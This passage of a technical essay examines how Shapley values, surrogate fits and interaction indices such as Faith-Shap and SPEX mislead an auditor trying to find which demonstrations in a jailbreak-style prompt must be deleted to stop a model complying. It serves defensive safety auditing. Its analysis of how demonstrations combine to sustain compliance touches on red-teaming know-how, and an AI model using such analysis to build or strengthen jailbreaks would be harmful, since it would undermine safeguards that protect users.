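Additive scores lose information, as any summary does. This is a problem for the auditor when prompts with the same scores differ on the point the auditor cares about, which can happen even when a score is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the results. A trial either applies a criterion or drops it, just as a prompt either includes a demonstration or leaves it out, so this case is closer to prompts than their theorem is. Suppose compliance is 10% with no demonstrations, 40% with A, 60% with B and 30% with both. A raises compliance by 30 points when added first and lowers it by 30 points when added second, so its Shapley value is zero, even though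 deleting it from the full prompt doubles compliance from 30% to 60%.

### Four rules for three demonstrations

Three demonstrations are enough to show the main failures. Under an additive rule, compliance is $|S|/3$, where $|S|$ is the number of demonstrations kept. Under the other three rules in the table, the model always complies if enough demonstrations are present and never complies otherwise. All four rules treat the demonstrations alike and give compliance of 0 for the empty prompt and 1 for the full one, so every Shapley value is 1/3. As before, the behaviour counts as stopped when compliance falls below 0.20.

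| Rule | Shapley value | Leave-one-out score | Surrogate weight | Surrogate intercept | R², surrogate | R², Shapley values as predictors | Smallest stopping set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | All three |
| All three needed | 1/3 | 1 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 3/7 | −0.90 | Any one |
| Any one enough | 1/3 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/7 | −0.90 | All three |
| Any two enough | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 3/4 | 0.67 | Any two |

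The surrogate is an ordinary least-squares fit in which all eight subsets of the three demonstrations count equally, as they would after many random halvings. A demonstration's weight is the average compliance on prompts that contain it minus the average on prompts that don't. When compliance requires all three demonstrations, the model complies on a quarter of the prompts containing A and on none of the others, so A's weight is 1/4.

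The Shapley values predict $|S|/3$ for every subset. When all three demonstrations are needed, this is off by 1/3 for each single demonstration and by 2/3 for each pair, so the squared errors add up to 5/3. The squared deviations from the average add up to only 7/8, so $R^2 = 1 - (5/3)/(7/8) = -0.90$, which is much worse than always predicting the average. Most of the error comes from fixing the intercept at $v(\varnothing) = 0$. With a free intercept, the same weights reach 0.38, close to the surrogate's 0.43.

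An auditor who reads the Shapley values as shares expects compliance of 2/3 after deleting one demonstration, 1/3 after two and 0 after three. This is correct under the additive rule. When all three demonstrations are needed, the first deletion brings compliance to 0, so an auditor who follows the scores deletes two demonstrations unnecessarily. When any one is enough, compliance is still 1 after two deletions. When any two are enough, compliance stays at 1 after the first deletion and falls to 0 after the second.

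Leave-one-out scores mislead in other cases. When all three demonstrations are needed, each gets a score of 1, which correctly predicts the effect of deleting that demonstration. But an auditor who takes the score to mean that the demonstration produces the behaviour by itself is wrong. Under the last two rules, the auditor sees only zeros and may wrongly conclude that the model is at fault rather than the demonstrations.

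The surrogate gives "all three needed" and "any one enough" the same weights and the same fit, although stopping compliance takes one deletion in the first prompt and three in the second. The two surrogates differ only in the intercept, which an auditor who reports just the scores leaves out. Even with the intercept, the surrogate for "any one enough" predicts compliance of 0.50 when every demonstration is gone. Switching to log-odds would not help. If compliance takes only two levels, say 2% and 98%, its log-odds also take only two levels, and an additive model fits them equally badly.

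*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds up the prediction errors that a set of scores makes over all possible deletions. It gives an exact lower bound on this total for any set of scores when the output is a product of features. If each feature is either present or absent, a product means that all of them are needed. With three demonstrations, each of the seven possible deletions then lowers compliance by 1. Scores of 1/2 for each demonstration give a total error of 2, the lowest possible, compared with 3 for Shapley values and 5 for leave-one-out scores.

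The paper conjectures that the smallest possible total error grows exponentially with the number of features, but the number of deletions also grows exponentially, so the average error can still be small. If a hundred demonstrations are all needed and each gets a score of 0.02, the average error over all deletions is only about 0.08. Nearly all of those deletions remove about half the demonstrations, whose scores add up to roughly 1, the correct drop. When only one demonstration is deleted, however, the predicted drop is 0.02 and the real drop is 1. The average error can therefore be low even when the scores fail completely on the deletion the auditor most wants to know about.

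### How thinning changes the scores

The surrogate weights in the table are calculated on the assumption that each demonstration stays in a thinned prompt with probability one half. Other probabilities could be used, and they would produce different scores from the same model and prompt. If each demonstration stays with probability $p$, the weight is $p^2$ when all three are needed, because A makes a difference only if both the others are there. It is $(1-p)^2$ when any one is enough, because A matters only if both the others are gone, and $2p(1-p)$ when any two are enough.

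| Rule | Weight at $p = 0.1$ | Weight at $p = 0.5$ | Weight at $p = 0.9$ | Average over all $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1/3 |
| All three needed | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1/3 |
| Any one enough | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1/3 |
| Any two enough | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 1/3 |

The pattern holds for every value function. As $p$ approaches 1, the weights approach the leave-one-out scores. As $p$ approaches 0, they approach the effect of adding each demonstration to an empty prompt. Their uniform average over $p$ equals the Shapley values. An auditor can therefore use light thinning ($p$ near 1) to test whether a demonstration is necessary and heavy thinning ($p$ near 0) to test whether it is sufficient. Random halving ($p = 1/2$) shows neither unless the rule is close to additive.

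The fit also depends on $p$. At $p = 0.9$, when all three examples are needed, the surrogate's R² rises from 0.43 to 0.90, and the surrogate correctly predicts that deleting one example brings compliance below 0.20. When any one example is enough, R² falls to 0.03. A good fit is therefore evidence only about prompts with a similar share of examples deleted.

### A threshold among 128 demonstrations

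Long prompts make this much more serious. If a prompt contains 128 interchangeable demonstrations and the model complies whenever at least 32 remain, the auditor has to delete 97 to stop the behaviour.

Every leave-one-out score is 0, because the remaining 127 demonstrations are enough. Every Shapley value is 1/128 whatever the threshold, so the auditor can't use these values to tell how many demonstrations to delete. The auditor would have to delete 127 if two demonstrations were enough, but only one if all 128 were needed.

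Estimated Shapley values can be more misleading than exact ones because they may look more informative. In any order of insertion, the 32nd demonstration to go in gets all the credit and the others get none. An auditor who samples 20 orders therefore gets at most 20 demonstrations with positive scores and at least 108 with zero. A few demonstrations would seem to be responsible, although all 128 have the same effect.

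Suppose an auditor fits a surrogate to thinned prompts, each keeping a random half of the demonstrations. A thinned prompt keeps 64 demonstrations on average, with a standard deviation of 5.7, so the threshold of 32 is more than five standard deviations below the average. Only about two thinned prompts in a billion fall under it. In any realistic sample the model therefore complies every time, and the surrogate's weights are all zero. Testing the surrogate on unseen thinned prompts doesn't help, because R² compares the errors with the variation in the measurements, and these measurements don't vary.

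Thinning the prompt more heavily solves part of the problem. If each demonstration is kept with probability one quarter, about half of the thinned prompts comply. The weights rise to about 0.08, R² is about 0.64, and the fitted line correctly crosses 50% compliance at about 32 demonstrations. But the same line predicts a compliance rate of more than 800% for the full prompt. The auditor also needs some idea of where the threshold is before choosing how heavily to thin, and that threshold may have been what they set out to find.

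### Irrelevant features with high scores

In the examples so far, the scores fail to distinguish between prompts that differ. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make a stronger claim in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, that Shapley values can rank features in the wrong order. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which nothing can be dropped, and irrelevant otherwise.

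They checked all 65,536 yes/no functions of four yes/no features at all 16 inputs. For 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one at one or more inputs. A function counts towards that 62% even if this reversal occurs at only one of its 16 inputs. Across all the functions, it occurs at about 10% of inputs. In classifiers trained on six small datasets, the share of inputs with a reversal ranged from 3% to 59%. For one of these classifiers, at least two of the three top-ranked features were irrelevant at about a quarter of the inputs.

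*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), a sequel by the same two researchers, proves that functions with these reversals exist for every number of features from four upwards. It also gives lower bounds on how many there are, which it describes as fairly loose. As a share of all functions, these bounds shrink towards zero as the number of features grows, so the proof does not show that such functions are common.

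One of their functions outputs 1 if the fourth feature is 1 and exactly one of the first three is 0. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is 0. Fixing the first three features at 1 guarantees that output, and fixing the fourth never helps guarantee it. Yet the fourth has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others.

The 0.17 is computed correctly. The value function is the classifier's average output over all inputs that agree with the case on the features in $S$. When the fourth feature is 0, the output is always 0, so setting that feature to 1 raises the average. Shapley values measure that rise, while Huang and Marques-Silva ask which features guarantee the output. A person who wants to know why the output was 0 needs to know which features guarantee it, and would look at the wrong feature if they relied on Shapley values.

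The reversal cannot occur in quite this form in a prompt. If an auditor scores demonstrations by deleting them and defines relevance by the same deletions, an irrelevant demonstration always has an exact Shapley value of zero, because removing it from any subset changes nothing. A relevant demonstration can still score zero, as demonstration A did above because its two large effects cancelled.

### Whether the game fits the question

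Shapley values solve the problem of dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that people who ask for an explanation usually have a different problem, and that good mathematical properties in the payoff problem do not make Shapley values suitable for theirs.

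Additive scores depend on which examples count as separate players, and this is hard to decide. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact duplicate of a feature to the list changes every feature's score, even though the model behaves as before. The same thing happens in a prompt. If a second copy of B with no further effect is added to the opening section's worked example, A's Shapley value rises from 0.29 to 0.36, while B's falls to 0.11 and the copy also gets 0.11. A now appears more than three times as important as B, although A's effect hasn't changed. An auditor who merges near-duplicates before scoring will therefore report quite different scores from one who doesn't.

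Kumar and colleagues also question the axioms that single out the Shapley value. One axiom requires the scores for the sum of two games to equal the sum of the scores for each. This is natural if the model is a sum, but it has no obvious meaning for other models, and the resulting scores may be uninformative. In their example, the model is a product of independent features that each average zero, and every feature gets an equal share of the output even if one is far larger than the rest. The rule that all three demonstrations are needed has the same structure.

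Their third argument concerns the kind of answer people look for. Drawing on research in philosophy and psychology, they note that people explain an event by contrasting it with something that did not happen, and tend to prefer necessary causes to merely sufficient ones. They borrow an example about beetles that grow long wings at certain temperatures if they carry either of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people name the temperature as the cause, because the wings would not have grown without it but would still have grown if one mutation had been missing. Kumar and colleagues consider it a mistake to divide the outcome among the temperature and the two mutations.

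Calculating the scores for the beetles makes the complaint look a little weaker. If the outcome is 1 when the wings grow long, the temperature's Shapley value is 2/3 and each mutation's is 1/6, so the ranking agrees with what people say. But the reader can't tell from 2/3 that changing the temperature alone would have prevented the long wings. The leave-one-out scores of 1, 0 and 0 do show this, but they don't show that removing both mutations would also have worked.

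Some of their other objections are weaker when applied to prompts. They object that the values substituted for a removed feature may produce combinations unlike anything the model saw in training, but an auditor can delete a demonstration without substituting anything. They also object that Shapley values explain why the output differs from the average output, which may not correspond to any real case. For a prompt, the comparison is with $v(\varnothing)$, the value for the prompt with no demonstrations, and the auditor can run that prompt and inspect the output.

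### Replies to the objection

Defenders of additive scores can first object to the worst-case reasoning. In the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, a test fails if it fails on a single model in the class, however contrived. Similarly, a 1,013-dimensional family of value functions shares one set of scores, but real prompts may cluster near the additive member rather than spread evenly through the family.

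*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes this reply more precise. It defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down the functions that the user considers plausible. SHAP scores are uninformative about decision trees in general, but become informative if the user can assume that the tree has limited depth. For prompts, the corresponding assumption would be a limit on how many demonstrations can interact at once. If ten demonstrations interact only in pairs, the value function has 55 free values instead of 1,023. The ten Shapley values then leave 45 dimensions undetermined, compared with none if the demonstrations don't interact.

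Defenders of additive scores need to show, through measurements on models, that interactions between examples are limited. Until an auditor has that evidence, the theory justifies neither trusting the scores nor dismissing them.

Another reply is that auditors can detect poor scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues advise users to test a surrogate on thinned contexts that it was not fitted to, and an R² of 3/7 would make a careful auditor doubt the scores. Running this test is a sound habit even when the scores look plausible.

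The warning from a poor fit has limits. "Any two enough" has an R² of 3/4, which many people would accept, and the 128-demonstration prompt gives no R². The auditor also cannot tell from a poor fit what to delete, because "all three needed" and "any one enough" fit equally badly but require opposite actions.

The most developed published reply concerns the value function. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, two of whom had made the original charge about irrelevant features, put the blame on the averaging of outputs and not on Shapley values as such. Change what $v$ measures, and the known reversals disappear. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe the replacement:

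$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With this value function, a feature's Shapley value is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The same paper extends the original criticism to models with smooth, continuous outputs, so the reversals do not depend on yes/no functions. It also compares the top five features under the old and new scores for classifiers on 11 datasets, measuring their overlap from 0 to 1. Létoffé and colleagues see essentially no correlation between the two rankings, but that is too strong for some of the smaller datasets. The average overlap was 0.84 for a dataset on irises and 0 for images of handwritten digits.

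An auditor could adopt the same idea by counting a set of demonstrations as sufficient if the model complies whenever they are present, whatever else is in the prompt. That would remove cancelling effects like those of demonstration A, but it would not help the auditor find a stopping set. Under the rules "all three needed", "any one enough" and "any two enough", the values are already only 0 or 1 and adding a demonstration never lowers them, so the value function does not change. Every Shapley value is still 1/3 under all three rules, but the auditor has to delete one demonstration under the first, three under the second and two under the third.

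## The view that scores for combinations repair the defect

Supporters of interaction indices accept that one score per demonstration leaves out too much, so they propose scoring pairs and larger groups as well. If demonstrations A and B raise compliance only when both are present, the pair gets its own score, and the auditor no longer has to divide the effect between them.

Pair scores correct only some of the failures described in the previous section. Scores for larger groups correct the rest, but there are very many of them. Recent methods therefore search for the few combinations that matter instead of scoring every one.

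### What a pair adds

Interaction indices are built from the second difference. For demonstrations $i$ and $j$ and a set $S$ that contains neither, it is

$$\Delta_{ij} v(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

This is the effect of adding $i$ when $j$ is present, minus the effect of adding $i$ when $j$ is absent. A positive value means the two reinforce each other, and a negative value means they partly replace each other. The interaction of 0.42 in the opening section's worked example was a second difference with $S$ empty.

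With three or more demonstrations, the second difference depends on $S$. Suppose any two of three demonstrations, A, B and C, are enough for compliance. In an otherwise empty prompt, A and B have a second difference of +1, because neither works alone but the two work together. When C is present, adding either A or B is enough, so their second difference is −1. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows more generally that a pair of inputs to a neural network can behave differently depending on how much of the remaining input is present. A single score for the pair is therefore either an average over these situations or the value for just one of them.

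### Two complete expansions

Two expansions describe the value function without losing anything, and every index in this section can be computed from either. The Möbius expansion gives each group $S$ a coefficient

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T), \qquad\text{so that}\qquad v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T)$$

The coefficient is what the group adds beyond everything its smaller subgroups add, and it applies only when all the members are present. For a pair, it is the second difference in an otherwise empty prompt.

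The Fourier expansion uses different building blocks:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S), \qquad v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

Here each term's sign depends on whether the prompt contains an even or odd number of its group's members. These terms are harder to interpret, but they are uncorrelated across random halvings of the prompt. The square of each coefficient (apart from the constant, $F(\varnothing)$) is therefore the variance that its group accounts for. A linear surrogate captures only the variance that single demonstrations account for, so its R² cannot exceed their share of the total.

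A rule can have few nonzero coefficients in one expansion and many in the other. If a model complies only when all ten demonstrations are present, the Möbius expansion of that rule has a single nonzero coefficient, equal to 1. Its Fourier expansion has 1,024 nonzero coefficients, all of the same magnitude.

### Three interaction indices

Each expansion has $2^n$ coefficients, so an index usually stops at some maximum group size, or order, $\ell$. The three best-known indices differ in how they handle the effects of larger groups. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) compares them and proposes the third.

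Under all three, the scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the scores for each, demonstrations that behave identically get identical scores, and any group containing a demonstration that never has an effect gets zero.

**The Shapley interaction index** averages differences over everything else that could be in the prompt:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|S|-|T|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\; \Delta_S v(T)$$

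For a pair, $\Delta_S$ is the second difference, and for a triple it is the amount by which a third demonstration changes the second difference of the other two. For a single demonstration, the formula gives the ordinary Shapley value. The score for a pair $\{i, j\}$ equals the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ is always in the prompt, minus its Shapley value when $j$ is always out.

The Shapley values and pair scores together do not add up to the total effect, because the Shapley values alone already do. Tsai and colleagues consider this a serious drawback, since the scores then cannot be read as shares of the total.

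There is a useful relation to the auditor's questions, though. In Möbius terms, the pairwise score is the sum of $m(T)/(|T|-1)$ over all groups $T$ that contain the pair. Adding up all the pairs that include $i$ cancels the denominators and leaves

$$\sum_{j \ne i} I(\{i,j\}) = \text{LOO}_i - \bigl[v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr]$$

A demonstration's pair scores add up to its leave-one-out score minus its effect when used alone. A large positive total means that the demonstration has most of its effect only when other demonstrations are present, and a large negative total means that other demonstrations can substitute for it. An auditor who wants only this total can get it from a few direct measurements, without computing the pair scores.

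**The Shapley-Taylor index** does add up to the total effect. It sets the score of every group smaller than $\ell$ to its Möbius coefficient. Groups of exactly $\ell$ members get a weighted average of differences, which absorbs the effects of all larger groups:

$$I^{\text{ST}}(S) = \frac{\ell}{n!} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} |T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!\; \Delta_S v(T) \qquad \text{for } |S| = \ell$$

At second order, a single demonstration's score is therefore its effect when added to an empty prompt. This is exactly what the auditor needs to judge sufficiency, but it leaves out the demonstration's effect when other demonstrations are present.

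Tsai and colleagues give an example in which this goes badly wrong. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each adds one unit to the output, but every pair loses 0.2 units to friction. A team of five or six produces three units, while one person alone or all eleven together produce nothing. Every first- and second-order Shapley-Taylor score is zero. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to construct the example.

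**Faith-Shap** treats the scores as a fitted model. It chooses a score $E(T)$ for every group of up to $\ell$ members so as to minimise

$$\sum_{S} \mu(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\,|T| \le \ell} E(T)\Bigr)^2, \qquad \mu(S) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

while matching the empty and full prompts exactly. With $\ell = 1$ this gives ordinary Shapley values. Tsai and colleagues prove that no other index of this fitted kind has the three shared properties and also adds up to the total effect. Since each score depends on the best overall fit, the scores for single demonstrations change when the auditor decides to include pairs.

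### The four rules again

The previous section used four rules for three demonstrations to show where single scores fail. The table below gives the full Möbius expansion and the second-order scores of each index for these rules. Under each rule the demonstrations are interchangeable, so the table needs only one number per group size.

| Rule | Möbius: single, pair, triple | Shapley interaction: single, pair | Shapley-Taylor: single, pair | Faith-Shap: single, pair |
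|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1/3, 0, 0 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 |
| All three needed | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3, 1/2 | 0, 1/3 | −1/6, 1/2 |
| Any one enough | 1, −1, 1 | 1/3, −1/2 | 1, −2/3 | 5/6, −1/2 |
| Any two enough | 0, 1, −2 | 1/3, 0 | 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 0 |

Pair scores help distinguish the middle two rules, which Shapley values and surrogate weights did not separate. All three indices give the pairs opposite signs.

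Faith-Shap scores also lead to better predictions. When all three demonstrations are needed, the second-order scores predict compliance of 1/6 after one deletion, which is below the 0.20 cut-off, so the auditor correctly stops there. When any one is enough, the scores correctly predict high compliance until the last demonstration is gone. The predictions are not exact, and one is an impossible 7/6, but they give the right size of stopping set for three of the four rules, compared with two for Shapley values alone.

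The remaining rule, "any two enough", looks exactly additive under both the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap, because its second differences of +1 and −1 average to zero. An auditor who computes the pair scores to check for interactions finds none and wrongly concludes that the single scores can safely be added.

Shapley-Taylor avoids that mistake but gives "any two enough" and "all three needed" the same scores, 0 for each demonstration and 1/3 for each pair, although the auditor has to delete two demonstrations in the first case and only one in the second. When all three are needed, no pair has any effect without the third demonstration, so the pair scores of 1/3 are the triple's effect divided among the pairs. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in data on particle jets, where a triangle of strong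 pairwise links may reflect one three-way effect or three unrelated pairwise ones.

An auditor who computed both kinds of score could separate these four rules, but no second-order index separates them by itself. Every index separates them at third order, but it then produces seven scores. The three demonstrations have only seven free compliance rates, so the auditor could just as well read those rates directly.

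Longer prompts allow some compression, but they also make the scores ambiguous again. Ten demonstrations have 175 singles, pairs and triples, compared with 1,023 free compliance rates, so prompts can differ in 848 dimensions without any of the scores changing.

Checking R², the usual test for a surrogate, does not remove the problem either. Adding pair terms to the linear surrogate raises its R² from 0.43 to 0.86 both when all three demonstrations are needed and when any one is enough. When any two are enough, R² stays at 0.75. An auditor who sees no improvement may decide that the remaining quarter of the variation is noise, when all of it comes from the interaction among all three demonstrations.

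### Searching for the large interactions

Stopping at pairs is one way to keep the list short. Another is to allow groups of any size and keep only the large coefficients, as *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) does. It assumes that only a few Fourier coefficients are large, and finds them without going through all the possible groups.

SPEX sends the model a planned set of thinned inputs. The plan sorts the $2^n$ coefficients into 256 bins, and the measurements give the total in each bin. If large coefficients are rare, most bins contain at most one, but the total does not reveal which group of inputs that coefficient belongs to. To identify the group, SPEX repeats the measurements with chosen inputs switched between present and absent. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched inputs, so the pattern of signs identifies the group. SPEX uses an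 error-correcting code, of a kind developed for digital communication, to recover the group even if some signs are wrong. It then subtracts the coefficients it has found and searches again, using three different sortings in all.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on the words of film reviews, the sentences of encyclopedia articles, and the words of paragraphs that require arithmetic or sorting. They used DistilBERT, a small text classifier, for the reviews and Llama-3.2-3B for the other two. On 10,000 versions of each text with random parts removed, SPEX predicted the model's output up to 20% better than methods that score each word or sentence separately. In one example with 128 sentences, its top three-way interaction consisted of the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

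They also used SPEX to debug a mistake. They gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track, and asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative four-way interaction among those two occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", which scores for single words could not have shown. This interaction suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

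SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) needs roughly a tenth as many. It removes inputs at random and trains boosted trees to predict the model's output from which inputs remain. Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A tree might first split on whether sentence 4 is present and, if it is, then on whether sentence 9 is, so each path through the tree represents a combination. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest.

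Trees grow one question at a time, so they find a combination most easily if some of its members already matter separately. Butler and colleagues therefore checked whether the subsets of a group with a large interaction usually have large interactions too. For each group with one of the $k$ largest coefficients, they calculated the share of its immediate subsets (those with one member removed) that were also among the $k$ largest. The average share stayed above 80% on 20 examples from film reviews and image captions.

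That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the average includes single inputs. The only immediate subset of a single input is the empty set, so every single input scores 100% as long as the constant term is among the $k$ largest. The rule "any two enough" has five nonzero coefficients: the constant, three singles and one triple. None of the triple's pairs are included, yet the rule scores 80%. Butler and colleagues report two other measures of the same tendency, and the performance of the trees is better evidence for their claim than this average is. The models in this check were DistilBERT and CLIP, which matches images with captions, so the result may not hold for chat models.

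The main comparison used inputs with 60 to 512 parts. The number of thinnings ranged from twice a rough theoretical minimum at the lower end to four to eight times that minimum at the upper end. ProxySPEX's held-out fit was about 15 to 25% better than that of LASSO, the penalised linear surrogate. ProxySPEX kept improving with more thinnings, while LASSO levelled off. LASSO should have kept improving too if it had only lacked data, so the plateau is good evidence that weighted sums missed something real.

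In earlier tests by Kang and colleagues, Shapley values did worse than LASSO, with R² below 0. This does not necessarily mean they were calculated incorrectly, since exact Shapley values had an R² of −0.90 under two of the four rules.

The choice of scale alone does not seem to explain why the linear fit levelled off. The fit also levelled off in the film-review test, which used a logit, an unbounded score much like the log-odds ContextCite uses. Sums often fit better in log-odds, so scale may still have put the linear surrogates at a disadvantage in the two question-answering tests, which measured how unlikely the original answer was under the model.

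The bigger gap is between these tests and a safety audit. The inputs were words, sentences and image patches, not demonstrations in jailbreak prompts. To remove a word, the researchers replaced it with a placeholder, while an auditor would delete the whole demonstration. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to training images, whose role is closer to that of demonstrations. They found redundancy among near-duplicates and reinforcement between images of different classes, but the outcome they measured was how a test image was classified.

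### Interaction scores for prompts and agents

In 2026 several researchers measured interactions between larger parts of prompts. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) came closest to studying demonstrations, in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*. They asked Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B for the answer to 3 + 2. The prompt could include any of ten worked sums, five right and five wrong, and could also include one of seven instructions. They tested all 8,192 combinations. The separate effects of the parts explained 72% of the variation in scores for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B. Each prompt's score was exact, with no sampling noise, so most of the remaining 23 to 28% must come from interactions.

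*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components in an agent's prompt: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On multi-step questions with Llama-3.1-8B, an additive model predicted left-out combinations better than a model that also included pair terms, with R² of 0.87 against 0.75. The pair model had 16 parameters to estimate from 32 measurements and evidently fitted some of the noise.

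Liu concludes that the components combine mainly by addition. The high R² is weak evidence for that conclusion, because tool use alone accounts for about 86% of the variation in the published scores. Agents without it also lacked the command for submitting an answer, so they were bound to score badly. Among agents with tool use, structured reasoning and reflection each lowered the score by about 0.07, but adding both lowered it by only 0.01. The resulting three-way Möbius coefficient, +0.175, was the largest interaction in the data. Its confidence interval runs from 0.004 to 0.352, so the finding is tentative, but it is the kind of effect that pair scores can misrepresent.

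Interactions can also be small. *When More Data Is Not Enough* (2026) varied five pieces of context in prompts for personalised content and rated how appropriate the results were. Only three interactions were distinguishable from zero, at +0.026, −0.040 and +0.028.

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, applied second differences to a robot controlled by a vision-and-language model, across 30 manipulation tasks. They treated each type of input during each phase of a task as a separate part, and averaged the second differences over different sets of other parts. They note that this average does not approximate the Shapley interaction index. Where two parts interacted negatively, the later one raised the success rate about 3.3 times as much when the earlier one was missing as when it was present. Leave-one-out scores would then understate the effects of both parts.

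None of these studies measured refusals, but they show that parts of a prompt interact and that the size of these interactions varies greatly between tasks.

### What the extra scores cost

A prompt with 128 demonstrations has 8,128 pairs and 341,376 triples. Even computing just the second differences for pairs in the full prompt takes 8,257 values of $v$: one for the full prompt, 128 for the single deletions, and 8,128 for the pair deletions.

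Supporters reply that no one has to measure each group separately, because every thinned prompt gives information about many groups at once. Butler and colleagues set the number of thinned prompts at $n \log_2 n$ times a factor between two and eight, which for 128 demonstrations would be between 1,792 and 7,168.

Those budgets assume one pass per measurement. If the auditor instead estimates each compliance rate from 20 sampled responses, the budgets rise to between about 36,000 and 143,000 responses.

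Sampling noise also affects the scores of larger groups more. A triple's Möbius coefficient combines eight measured rates. If each rate is near one half and comes from 20 responses, its standard error is 0.11, and the coefficient's is 0.32. Reducing the coefficient's standard error to 0.05 would take about 800 responses for each of the eight prompts. Kang and colleagues prefer the Fourier expansion partly because it keeps measurement noise small, whereas the Möbius expansion can amplify it. But converting the results into Möbius coefficients, which are easier to interpret, can still amplify the noise.

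Newer estimators get more accuracy from each model call. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) also trains boosted trees, but calculates the interaction scores directly from the trees, which is much faster than going through Fourier coefficients. It then estimates how far the trees' scores differ from the model's and corrects for the difference. Across 54 datasets, this method had lower error than ProxySPEX.

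The correction becomes unreliable for larger groups. For groups of $k$ members, the bound on its variance grows as $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of calls. With $n = 128$ demonstrations, keeping the same bound for triples as for pairs takes 128 times as many calls. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. Without the correction, the auditor gets the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the language model.

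### Many interchangeable demonstrations

SPEX and ProxySPEX work when a few interactions are much larger than the rest. Kang and colleagues say that SPEX can fail otherwise. A long prompt full of similar demonstrations may not meet this condition, because if the demonstrations are interchangeable, all groups of the same size have the same coefficient.

Butler and colleagues found that about 200 Fourier coefficients were enough to match the full fit in their tests. With 128 interchangeable demonstrations, 200 coefficients would cover the constant, the 128 single demonstrations and only 71 of the 8,128 pairs. Since all the pairs have equal coefficients, the choice of 71 would be arbitrary, and the auditor might believe that those pairs were special.

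Pair scores can fail to reveal interactions even when they are computed exactly. In the previous section's prompt, the model complies whenever at least 32 of 128 demonstrations remain. Each demonstration has a leave-one-out score of zero and no effect alone, so by the relation given earlier, its pairwise Shapley interactions must add up to zero. Since they are all equal, each one is zero. The same is true for every threshold from 2 to 127. In all these prompts, the Shapley values and pair scores match those of a plain sum.

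Faith-Shap does better. For a threshold of $k$ among $n$ interchangeable demonstrations, its second-order pair score works out as

$$\frac{12\,\bigl(k - \tfrac{n+1}{2}\bigr)}{n(n^2-1)}$$

which changes with the threshold. With $k = 32$ and $n = 128$, each pair gets about −0.00019. That looks negligible, but there are 8,128 pairs and together they contribute −1.5. The fitted curve crosses 50% compliance at about 29 demonstrations, not far from the true 32, whereas Shapley values alone put the crossing at 64. An auditor who discarded small scores to keep the list short would throw this information away.

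The auditor would also need measurements taken below the prompt's threshold. ProxySPEX removes about half of a prompt's examples at random, which would almost never take this prompt below that threshold, so the trees would have no more to learn from than the linear surrogate did.

The best reply to this objection is that interchangeable demonstrations are simple in a different way, because if only their number matters, 129 compliance rates, one for each possible count, describe the whole prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses OR terms, which turn on when at least one member of a group is present, alongside the usual AND terms. A single OR term can describe the case where any one demonstration is enough, however many there are. The case where at least 32 of 128 are needed still has no short description in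 AND and OR terms, so the auditor would have to suspect that the demonstrations are interchangeable and test for it.

### Lists that people cannot read

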